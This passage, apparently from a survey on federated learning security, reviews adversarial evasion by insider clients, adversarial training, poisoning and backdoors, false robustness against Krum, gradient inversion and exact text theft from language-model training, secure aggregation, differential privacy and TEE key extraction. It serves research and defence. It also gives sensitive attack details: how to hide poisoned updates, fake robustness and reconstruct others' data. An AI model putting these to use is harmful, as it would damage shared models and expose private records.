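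### Why clients make good attackers

PGD requires a copy of the model, and every client in a federation has one. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of a client that uses its own spam filter to write messages that get past everyone else's. The client does this on its own computer after training, so the attack leaves no trace in its updates. A model they trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients and no defence recognised 93 per cent of unaltered pictures and none of the pictures that another client had altered. Outsiders can train a substitute model and use it to alter pictures. This was almost as effective on CIFAR-10 but less so on photographs of faces, where the federation's model still recognised 13 per cent of the altered ones.

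A single hostile client can attack the shared model with manipulated inputs, however large the federation, whereas most poisoning attacks need a substantial share of the clients. A former client that kept its copy of the model can do the same.

The attacker's copy may differ from the victim's if clients adapt the global model to their own data. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied how well adversarial examples then pass from one client to another. If the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, an altered input x′ satisfies

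|ℓ(w_A; x′, y) − ℓ(w_V; x′, y)| ≤ ι ‖w_A − w_V‖

where w_A is the attacker's model, w_V the victim's and ι a constant. Both clients start each round from the same global model, so the distance on the right starts at zero. The limit that Xiong and colleagues derive for it grows with the number of local training steps and with the difference between the two clients' label frequencies. An attacker whose data resemble the victim's should therefore do best.

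In these experiments, attacks transferred less well between clients with less similar data, but this gave undefended models no useful protection. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, their accuracy under attack was below 1 per cent whether or not clients had similar data.

### The objective of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change to every example. In a federation, the objective is

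min_w Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (1 / nₖ) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

where δᵢ is the change to example i of client k, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the largest change to any of its numbers. PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, and ordinary gradient descent on the altered examples, with their correct labels, reduces the outer loss.

In the spam example, the filter would train on the altered message (0.40, 0.50) labelled as spam. One gradient step on the logistic loss, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from 3 and −2 to about 3.22 and −1.73, and the constant from −0.4 to 0.15. The altered message now scores 0.58, which is still the lowest score any permitted change can produce, so no permitted change gets this spam past the filter. Training also has to include altered versions of legitimate messages, or the filter would learn to block everything.

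The method takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ten steps raise the number of these pairs of passes per example from one to eleven. Because clients have limited computing power, *SAFE* (2026), a federated method for brain-computer interfaces, instead uses FGSM, which needs two pairs.

### What changes when clients train separately

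In federated adversarial training, each client makes adversarial examples from its own data with its own current model, and the server combines the updates as usual. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) were the first to try this, in *FAT*. They had 51 clients alter half of the examples in each batch, and compared the result with adversarial training on pooled data. In the table, ordinary accuracy is measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy under a PGD attack.

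| Dataset | Largest change, ε | Pooled: ordinary / robust (%) | Federated: ordinary / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2 / 92.8 | 99.1 / 90.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 89.3 / 80.4 | 88.7 / 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.2 / 38.6 | 70.3 / 35.6 |

A more realistic test used handwritten characters from 3,500 users, three of whom took part in each round. Training failed to converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial. It converged when clients made 10 per cent of their examples adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80 per cent afterwards, reaching 72.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary inputs and 33.7 per cent on adversarial ones. Training on pooled data reached 82.1 and 37.2 per cent. The accuracies on adversarial inputs are too optimistic, since a more thorough attack, with 100 steps and 40 random starting points, lowered them by 10 to 20 per cent.

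*Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (Shah, Dube and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of federated training from the effect of differences between clients' data. With five clients holding similar data, federated training on CIFAR-10 reached 74.5 per cent ordinary accuracy and 42 per cent robust accuracy, almost matching training on pooled data. When each client had mostly its own classes, these fell to 67 and 36 per cent. On handwritten characters, robust accuracy fell from 72 to 58 per cent while ordinary accuracy stayed at 84 per cent, so measuring only ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the loss. Adversarial training also took about 800 rounds to converge, compared with 300 for ordinary training.

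When clients hold different data, their models drift apart during local training, and adversarial examples make this worse. A client's model is already biased towards its own data, so the examples it generates are too, and training on them increases the bias. Longer local training brings quick gains at first, but this bias later reduces robust accuracy. Shah and colleagues proposed starting with many passes over the local data per round and gradually reducing the number. They also added a penalty for a client's model moving away from the others. After 50 rounds with ten clients and 50 local passes per round, the penalty alone raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.7 to 30.7 per cent.

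### Correcting for uneven data

A client with few examples of a class learns to predict it rarely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, correct for this in the loss function. If πᵢ(y) is the share of class y in client i's data and f(x̃) the network's scores for an adversarial example x̃, the client minimises

−log softmax( f(x̃) + log πᵢ )_y

If 90 per cent of a client's pictures show cats and 10 per cent show dogs, the correction adds −0.11 to the score for cats and −2.30 to the score for dogs. To classify a dog correctly during training, the network must therefore score "dog" at least 2.2 higher than "cat". Because the correction accounts for the imbalance, the network does not have to learn it, and clients' models become more alike.

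The table compares CalFAT with FedGAIRAT, which Chen and colleagues treat as the best of six alternatives. The five clients had very uneven class shares, and ε was 8/255. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is a harder test than PGD.

| Dataset | FedGAIRAT: ordinary / PGD / AutoAttack (%) | CalFAT: ordinary / PGD / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4 / 27.2 / 22.0 | 64.7 / 31.1 / 22.9 |
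| CIFAR-100 | 34.9 / 14.9 / 9.4 | 44.6 / 15.2 / 11.5 |
| SVHN | 58.4 / 36.7 / 31.6 | 84.2 / 41.7 / 32.6 |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 34.3 / 19.2 / 11.8 | 49.9 / 20.0 / 12.3 |

CalFAT mainly improves ordinary accuracy, by 10 to 26 percentage points, while accuracy against AutoAttack rises by at most about two. Its accuracy still falls when data is uneven across clients. On CIFAR-10, it reached 74.2 per cent ordinary accuracy and 44.7 per cent accuracy against PGD attacks when clients held similar data, but only about 41 and 16 per cent with 100 clients and uneven data.

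*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) changes the aggregation weights instead. Clients report their loss on adversarial examples, and the server gives more weight to those with the lowest losses. In a typical setting, the weight of one of five equal clients rises from 20 to 23 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with data that differed between clients, the method raised accuracy on unaltered images from 58.1 to 63.4 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.2 to 31.7 per cent.

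A hostile client can exploit the method by reporting a false low loss to gain weight. The method may also disadvantage clients with unusual data, as some robust aggregation rules do, if their losses stay high. In one experiment, however, the client with the most weight changed from round to round.

### Memory limits and language models

Robust models need to be large, which is a problem for phones. In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that using a network that needed five times the memory raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.6 to 79.7 per cent and robust accuracy from 54.3 to 56.8 per cent. On Caltech-256, which has larger pictures in 256 classes, ordinary accuracy rose from 25.6 to 46.6 per cent and robust accuracy from 13.5 to 19.8 per cent. A phone without enough memory can keep moving data to and from slower storage, but PGD multiplies these transfers.

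FedProphet divides the network into modules that clients train one after another. A simulated attack alters the input image when clients train the first module, and the previous module's output when they train each later one. If every module limits how much a small change in its input can grow, the whole network resists small changes to the image. The server adjusts the strength of the attack for each module, and clients with spare memory train several modules together.

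With seven modules, FedProphet cut the memory requirement by 80 per cent and trained 1.9 to 10.8 times faster than training that moved data to and from storage. On CIFAR-10, it reached 77.8 per cent ordinary and 59.2 per cent robust accuracy, about as good as training the whole network. On Caltech-256, when most devices were weak, its robust accuracy was 14.9 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent for training the whole network.

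Words cannot be changed by small amounts such as 8/255, so adversarial training for language models often alters embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. *FedEAT* (2025) does this in a federation and combines the updates with the geometric median instead of the average. In *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026), ten clients train a classifier of bank customers' questions. Each client has its own small generator, which learns to produce the harmful changes and can suit them to that client's data. Neither approach guarantees resistance to reworded text, because a new wording can change the embeddings by much more than the training allowed.

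*FedAPT* (2025) covers models that link pictures and text. Clients train only prompts, which are short sets of extra inputs to the model. A shared generator gives clients information about classes missing from their own data. FedAPT outperformed existing methods in tests on 15 datasets.

Xiong and colleagues combined adversarial training with a learned filter that weakens the parts of an image that attacks exploit. On CIFAR-10, with data that differed between clients, this raised one network's accuracy under attack from 47.5 to 56.7 per cent, but on images of house numbers accuracy rose only from 23.5 to 25.2 per cent. These attacks were generated using another client's model, so the figures are not comparable with results for PGD on the defended model itself.

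### Giving clients different models

Adversarial training protects less well against insiders, who can run PGD on the hardened model. Kim and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with personalisation. The clients jointly train three models, and each client mixes them in proportions that suit its own data, so an attacker does not know the victim's exact model. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

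| Training | Unaltered pictures (%) | Attack by another client (%) | Attack by an outsider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared model, adversarial training | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Personalised models | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Personalised models, adversarial training | 66 | 48 | 62 |
| Each client alone | 38 | 33 | 38 |

Personalisation made adversarial training more effective against insiders but less effective against outsiders, and it lowered accuracy on unmanipulated inputs by 14 percentage points. It would suit a federation that is more concerned about attacks from its members than from the public. The outsider's substitute model was not adversarially trained, so the 77 per cent figure may not hold against an outsider whose substitute is.

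### Adversarial training under poisoning

Kim and colleagues also had 10 of the 40 clients scramble their training labels. This clearly lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained models but harmed adversarially trained ones much less. The researchers suggest that adversarial training accustoms a model to abnormal data, but warn that a client could still overwhelm the average with very large updates.

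Adversarial training may make false updates harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger adversarial examples moved clients' models further from the combined model. An attacker who hides within the spread of honest updates can then send a larger false update. If the standard deviation of honest updates rose by half, for instance, the hidden shift that Baruch and colleagues designed would also grow by half, as would the error that a robust rule's guarantee allows.

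When clients have similar data, honest updates still seem close enough to each other for some robust rules to work well. In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues combined adversarial training on MNIST with three robust rules: Krum, Bulyan and a version of the trimmed mean that averages the values closest to the median. The hostile clients used the hidden shift against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, and a different attack against Krum.

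| Rule | Hostile clients among 51 | No attack: ordinary / robust (%) | Under attack: ordinary / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 99.0 / 92.8 | 94.0 / 46.2 |
| Bulyan | 12 | 99.1 / 92.7 | 96.6 / 79.0 |
| Krum | 24 | 97.4 / 81.8 | 88.4 / 0.3 |

Under the trimmed mean, the attack lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 percentage points but halved robust accuracy. Bulyan did better, but against half as many attackers. For both rules, the robust accuracy reported is the highest reached during training, and under the trimmed mean it soon fell.

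The attack on Krum produces a model that only appears robust. The attacker trains the model to output extremely large scores, which make it so confident that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. This leaves PGD with no direction to follow, and the model reached 82.0 per cent robust accuracy in a standard test. Scaling the scores down restored the gradient, and accuracy under attack fell to 0.3 per cent. The attacker got the false update past Krum by changing only the layer with the fewest parameters. The attack failed against the other two rules because they average several values for each parameter.

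Those rules give no protection in a round where most clients are hostile. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them hostile, and picked five for each round. With that hostile share, hostile clients are the majority in almost a quarter of rounds, but would be in only about 1 per cent if 50 clients were picked for each round.

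The hostile majority replaced the global model with one that had either false robustness or a backdoor. On MNIST, these two models reached robust accuracies of 95.2 and 94.1 per cent under standard PGD, compared with 92.0 per cent for an honestly trained model. The server could still detect them by certification, which calculates a range containing every output the model could give for any permitted change to an input. For changes of up to 0.1, certification guaranteed correct classification of 91.4 per cent of the test pictures for the honest model and none for either replacement.

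This check is weaker on harder data. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 1/255, it certified 60 per cent of pictures for the honest model and 41 per cent for the backdoored one. With changes of up to 8/255, the strength used in training, it certified none for any model. The server therefore also compared a worst-case loss from the same calculation, which was still much higher for the false models. An attacker who knew which pictures the server would check could not produce a working false model on CIFAR-10. The server needs its own data for these tests. Certification is also slow, so the server checked only 100 CIFAR-10 pictures.

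### Guarantees for the finished model

Randomised smoothing can also guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the prediction. The model classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the probability of that answer is at least p, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes of length up to 0.58.

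*Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) combined this method with federated adversarial training. The resulting models had certified robustness similar to centrally trained ones, and differences between clients' data had little effect. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) used randomised smoothing to measure the robustness of both shared and personalised models. Smoothing multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, because the model must classify many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee also covers only small changes: turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 1.7, about three times the limit in the example.

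## What updates reveal and what it costs to hide them

A client's update can reveal the data used to compute it. Suppose a hospital computes a gradient on one patient record with age 52, smoker status 1 (yes) and blood pressure 130. A neuron in the network's first layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. The gradient for each weight is the matching number from the record times a shared factor, and the gradient for the bias is the factor alone. If the factor is 0.02, the hospital sends 1.04, 0.02 and 2.60 for the weights and 0.02 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives the original values of 52, 1 and 130.

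If we add a second patient, aged 30, a non-smoker (0) with a blood pressure of 110 and a factor of 0.06, the gradients add up to 2.84, 0.02, 9.20 and 0.08. Dividing the first three by the last now gives 35.5, 0.25 and 115, which matches neither patient. Much of the research on gradient inversion is about separating such mixtures.

A more general method needs no such shortcut. The attacker makes up random inputs x̂ and labels ŷ, computes their gradient, and adjusts them to minimise

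‖∇ℓ(w; x̂, ŷ) − g‖²

where g is the gradient the client sent. If the two gradients become nearly equal, the made-up inputs often resemble the real ones.

When a client takes many local steps, the server has only the client's starting and final models. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) approximates the path between them with a curve and averages the gradient at seven points along it. Its reconstructions of small colour photographs had a typical error per pixel of about 5 per cent of the brightness range after 100 local steps and 7 per cent after 250, compared with about 18 and 24 per cent for a method designed for a single step. The networks were small, but the result undermines the assumption that longer local training hides the data.

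### One client reading the others' text

The attacks above need one client's own update, which normally only the server sees. Other clients see the global model, in which all updates are mixed. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that a client can recover whole sentences from this mixture while following the protocol. The attack processes text as tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model works with:

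1. The attacker subtracts the new global model from the old one and divides by the learning rate, which gives the average gradient G of all c clients. Removing its own gradient leaves the average of the others, (cG − G_own)/(c − 1). With four clients, an average of 0.5 and an own gradient of 0.8, the others average 0.4.
2. The model's input layer has one row of parameters for each token in the vocabulary. In many models, only the rows of tokens that occurred in the training text have a gradient, so the attacker can list those tokens.
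3. A search program builds candidate sentences from the list, one token at a time. It prefers continuations that fit the gradient of the output layer and read fluently.
4. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient that the sentence would have produced. The attacker accepts the sentence if this gradient is present in the mixture at a consistent strength for at least three of its tokens.
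5. The attacker subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences and starts again from step 2, until a pass finds nothing new.

In one test, the subtraction nearly doubled the number of sentences recovered. Four clients each trained a model with 160 million parameters on 32 film-review sentences. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes recovered another 49, all of them exact.

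Earlier attacks on text failed once the mixture held about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. They tested whether a token fits the space spanned by the gradient, but with that many tokens the gradient spans the whole space, so every token passes the test. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2 per cent of sentences exactly from mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Only one set-up reached four times, and it used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 16 clients that each had 64 sentences of up to 16 tokens.

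The attack requires clients to train all of the model's parameters. It also assumes that each client sends a single raw gradient, although recovery stayed the same in 20 tests with different numbers of local steps and different learning rates. The full attack also requires a parallel-residual model, such as Pythia or GPT-J, which runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel. Many other language models run them one after the other. Against one of these, GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, 38 of them exact, and found none when eight clients had 64 sentences each.

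Larger federations are safer, because recovery falls towards zero as the mixture grows. With 512 short sentences, the attack on the smallest model still recovered a little over 40 per cent of them. The attack is also less reliable on longer texts. When sentences could have up to 96 tokens, only two thirds of those it accepted were exact. A server that applied the Adam optimiser to the average gradient stopped the attack completely, but Shrikanth and colleagues did not try to adapt the attack to this defence. The threat is therefore greatest in a small federation that fine-tunes on short, sensitive texts. From a mixture of company emails, the attack recovered names, telephone numbers and medical remarks.

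A client can also extract text without using gradients. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues give the model the start of a sensitive sequence and let it generate the rest. Their attacker keeps the global models from intermediate rounds, because a model gradually forgets a client's text as training continues. The attack reconstructed up to 63 per cent of the sensitive data, and up to 71 per cent when the attacker also tampered with the parameters that change most when a model learns unusual strings, such as card numbers.

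### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can choose model parameters that separate the records mixed together in clients' updates. Suppose a hospital's patients are 30, 45 and 52 years old. The server sets one neuron to respond only to ages above 40 and another only to ages above 50. The first neuron's gradient combines the records of the two older patients, and the second neuron's gradient contains only the oldest patient's record. If each record is multiplied by the same factor in both gradients, subtracting the second from the first leaves the 45-year-old's record times its factor, and the server can recover the record by division.

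An earlier attack of this kind recovered up to 1,024 photographs from one batch in ten rounds by repeatedly halving such ranges. It gave the attacker no way to tell whether a range held one record or several. An attacker can recognise a failed reconstruction of a photograph, but a false patient record can look plausible. *No More Guessing* adds an algebraic test that certifies when a range holds exactly one record. The attacker then stops dividing that range and recovers the whole record, including the value the model was meant to predict.

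This attack needs a fully connected first layer and clients that take one gradient step on all their data. It also works only if clients don't check the model they receive. *Hear No Evil* (2025) looks for ways a client can detect an altered model and skip the round. An honest client loses little by skipping it, because training a manipulated model hardly improves the shared one.

### How robust aggregation can help a curious client

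Robust aggregation can make leaks to other clients worse. Krum, for example, selects one client's update and adds it to the old global model to form the new one, which exposes that update almost unmixed. Other rules also reduce the number of clients that contribute to the result.

In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained small image models across ten clients, one of which tried to reconstruct the others' pictures from successive global models. When that client only observed, its reconstructions tended to be more accurate under each of four defences (Krum, the median, DnC and FreqFed) than under plain averaging. Choosing the wrong defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 per cent.

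The attacker can also poison the training, because a poorly trained model reveals more about its data. Sending reversed updates damaged the model most and also tended to give the best reconstructions of the data. A defence suited to the attack can therefore improve privacy, as taking the median of the updates did against reversed updates on pictures of clothing. Against the same attack, DnC restored some of the model's accuracy but could make reconstruction easier.

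These results are less alarming than exact recovery of text, since the reconstructed pictures showed recognisable shapes but were far from perfect copies. The accompanying theorem gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error, so it doesn't prove that a better-trained model protects its data. A federation should test a robust rule for leaks as well as for accuracy.

### Hiding updates in a sum

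Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. In the usual protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number, here 100, so a masked value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99.

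Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2. A and B share the mask 35, A and C share 81, and B and C share 60.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 35 + 81 | 20 |
| B | 7 | − 35 + 60 | 32 |
| C | 2 | − 81 − 60 | 61 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 113, or 13 after division by 100 |

For a real model, each pair of clients agrees on a short key and expands it into one mask per parameter. If C drops out before sending anything, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. Clients therefore divide their keys into shares and give these to one another in advance, so that if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. A dishonest server that already had C's message could claim that C had dropped out and use the recovered masks to read the message. To prevent this, each client adds another mask of its own, and the others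 never reveal both kinds of mask for the same client.

The sum can still reveal a client's update. If A and B pool what they know, they can subtract their own updates from 13 to get C's. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needs only the average, so secure aggregation doesn't affect it. Yue and colleagues point out that encrypting updates on their way to the server doesn't help against a client either, because every client receives the finished global model.

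A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation by altering the model so that only one client has a non-zero update for certain parameters. The sum for each of those parameters is then that client's value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing a parameter's sum only if at least a set number of honest clients contributed to it. This requires clients to disclose which of their values are non-zero. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a server could extract general features of the clients' data even from ordinary sums, and notes that secure aggregation does not stop the server from changing the finished model.

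### Filtering updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation conflicts with the rules that detect false updates. If C replaces its update of 2 with −20, its message changes from 61 to 39, and neither number looks suspicious. The sum becomes 91, which stands for −9. Krum needs the distances between individual updates and the median needs their order, but the masks hide both. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) observes that robust rules generally assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

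#### Proofs about hidden updates

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update's norm is within a fixed limit without revealing anything else about the update. This allows norm bounding under secure aggregation. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines such a proof with a protocol that removes cheating clients instead of stopping the round. Each client encrypts its update with its own short key. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a committee of clients helps it recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the total.

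The protocol takes three message exchanges per aggregation, whereas the best earlier protocol with the same protection takes 9 to 13 with 500 to 2,000 clients. Most of the overhead comes from the proofs. On one processor core of a recent laptop, a client takes about 1 second for an update of 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for one of 16,000. The larger update is 660 kilobytes, about ten times its size as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The server takes about 15 milliseconds for each additional client.

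Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and exclude large language models. If a client's time per round kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about 15 minutes for a model with a million parameters and about ten days for one with a billion. A federation that fine-tunes only a small last layer could still use the proofs. Like other forms of norm bounding, the proofs would not stop a false update of ordinary length.

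The server can also prove that it aggregated the updates correctly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients publish commitments, which fix their updates without disclosing them. The server filters the updates by direction, and its proof covers the computation of the similarities, exclusions and weighted average. This protects clients against a server that manipulates the result, but the server needs access to the individual updates to produce the proof.

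#### Several servers

Clients can instead split each update between two servers. An update of 7 might become 62 for one server and 45 for the other, which add up to 107 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. Neither server learns anything about the update from its own number, but together they can compute with both numbers and could run any robust rule.

Additions take almost no extra work, but multiplications and comparisons require the servers to exchange messages. A simple version of Krum for ten clients and a million parameters squares 45 million hidden differences. If each takes 8 bytes, every server would send about 360 megabytes per round, which is manageable between data centres. With 5,000 phones, the same method would require 100 terabytes. Better protocols send less, but the median still requires a lot of communication because it depends on comparisons.

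The protection also disappears if the servers collude. Ma and colleagues argue that a company can rarely isolate its own servers from each other convincingly, and that outside servers add engineering work and operational risk. They note that industry has consistently used a single server. Hospitals or competing companies may find it easier to keep servers separate, since two members that distrust each other could each run one.

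#### Sums over groups

A third approach is to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group sums. Masking then takes less work. In a federation of 100 clients split into groups of 5, each client shares masks with 4 others instead of 99. As with bucketing, however, one hostile client corrupts the sum of its whole group.

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are hostile and the server forms the groups at random. With groups of five, about 42 per cent of the sums contain a false update, so on average most sums are honest and their median still works. With groups of ten, the share is about 67 per cent and the median fails. The server therefore has to keep groups small, which hides each client among only a few others. In groups of two, each client can work out the other's update if it learns their sum. Changing the groups between rounds can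 also leak information, because the server can compare overlapping sums if updates change slowly.

### Clipping and noise

None of these protocols limits what the final sum or the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's or one client's data, and any set S of possible results,

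P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

To achieve this for clients, the method first clips every update to a maximum length C, as in norm bounding. It then adds random noise proportional to C to hide what remains of any one client's influence. If the server adds noise with standard deviation C to each parameter of the sum, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.001C with 1,000 clients and 0.1C with ten. Small federations therefore lose more accuracy for the same protection of each client.

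Clients must trust the server in that version, because it sees their updates before adding noise. Under local differential privacy, each client adds the noise itself. If each of the 1,000 clients adds as much noise as the server would, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.03, about 30 times as high as when the server adds it. Clients can avoid most of this extra noise by each adding a small part of the total and using secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the sum with all the noise in it.

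Differential privacy also limits poisoning because it clips updates and adds noise, as the backdoor defence FLAME does. If an honest server applies differential privacy to whole clients with ε = 1, replacing one honest client with a hostile one can raise the probability of a successful backdoor from 1 per cent to no more than about 2.7 per cent. Each additional hostile client multiplies this limit by e. With five, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, so the guarantee no longer rules out a backdoor that almost always succeeds. Noise that clients add themselves gives no such guarantee, because a hostile client can leave it out.

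Noise that is too weak can give a false sense of safety. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack recovered 100 sentences exactly without noise, but none when any tested amount was added to the gradients. Clipping alone had no effect. Noise also completely stopped an older attack on text, but *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that tolerates noise. It adjusts the numbers representing each token until they fit the space spanned by the gradient, instead of testing tokens with a strict threshold.

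Kalikman and colleagues tested an attack by a server that sees one client's gradient for a model with 4 billion parameters. Without noise, the reconstruction of a 16-token text scored 98.8 out of 100 for overlap with the original. With a noise level of 0.001 it still scored 71.1, although noise began to harm the model's accuracy only above 0.01. When the gradient combined eight texts, the score at 0.001 fell to 19.4. The result suggests that choosing a noise level only by its effect on accuracy is unsafe. It doesn't contradict the guarantee of differential privacy, because the noise was added without the full procedure that the guarantee requires.

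In tests with ten clients, Yue and colleagues found that stronger noise has a drawback. A smaller ε means stronger protection of individual training examples.

| Local noise | ε | Digits, no poisoning (%) | Clothing, no poisoning (%) | Clothing, one client planting a backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No guarantee | 80.9 | 73.4 | 58.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 58.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 78.3 | 63.8 | 31.0 |
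| 7 | 1.2 | 77.8 | 59.2 | 16.5 |

On the clothing data, strong noise lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points without an attack and by 42 with one. It also made it easier for the curious client to reconstruct data in the first 20 rounds, probably because it slowed training. This result describes how well one particular attack works, and the formal privacy limit set by ε still holds.

### The proved cost of combining privacy and robustness

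Local noise makes honest updates differ more, which gives attackers more room to hide. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that some loss from this combination is unavoidable. They consider a server that follows the protocol but may study everything it receives, so each client must protect its own data. With n clients, f of them Byzantine, m examples per client and d parameters, the error of any method is at least of the order

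d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

leaving out logarithmic factors. G measures how much the honest clients' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of robustness alone, the error from differing data that longer training cannot remove. The middle term is the additional cost of having both.

The middle term, which reflects the conflict, is f/d times the first, which reflects privacy. If ten hospitals, two of them hostile, train 12,810 parameters, the middle term is less than a five-thousandth of the first. The conflict is therefore real but small in this formula, provided the server uses a suitable aggregation rule. For the median and the geometric median, the known guarantees multiply the middle term by d, which would make it twice the first term for these hospitals.

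Allouah and colleagues reach the lower limit, up to logarithmic factors, with a rule that averages the set of n − f updates whose greatest variance in any direction is smallest. The server has 45 possible sets to compare with ten clients and two attackers, but about 5 × 10²⁰ with 100 clients and 20 attackers, so an exact search is practical only in a small federation. The matching result also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

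The amount of data matters more than the conflict between privacy and robustness. Because m, the number of records, is squared, a hospital's two privacy terms are 100 times smaller if it has 10,000 records instead of 1,000. The trade-off also depends on whether the server is trusted. Other researchers have shown that privacy and robustness can support each other when the server may see the data and only the published model needs protection.

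### Aggregation inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment lets a server filter individual updates without showing them to its operator. The processor encrypts the memory that the aggregation code uses. It also signs a fingerprint of the code with a key built into the hardware (remote attestation). Clients check the signature, then encrypt their updates so that only the approved code can read them. That code can run Krum, compare updates with trusted data, add noise for differential privacy, and release only the result. It runs at close to ordinary speed, unlike most cryptographic alternatives.

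Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, published on 2 October 2026, announced a new federated learning system based on trusted execution environments, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. The system moves computation from phones to the server, which makes training faster and more accurate and lets more devices take part. If the training itself moved to the server, the training examples would leave the phone in encrypted form. Their privacy would then depend on the hardware and the approved code, whereas federated learning originally relied on the data staying on the device.

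The TEE.fail attack showed in October 2025 how much trust this requires. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device from parts costing less than 1,000 dollars, placed it between a server's memory and its main board, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The memory encryption in these processors always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, so repeated values reveal patterns. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations.

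An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one. Clients would then verify a valid signature and send their updates to a machine whose owner can read them. Extracting a key from one machine may be enough, unless clients also check which machine signed the attestation and where it is located. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are meant to withstand.

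The hardware still protects against remote intruders and other customers of the same cloud, because they cannot attach a device to the memory. The data centre operator can, and in Google's case the operator is also the party from whom users expect protection. Attestation then shows what software the operator claims to run, and that claim relies on the operator's own physical security. Hospitals can reduce the risk by placing the server with a party that has no interest in their data and letting members inspect it. If the hardware fails, noise added inside the protected area does not limit the leak, but noise that each client adds before sending an update still does.

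## Software, hardware and insiders in the data centre

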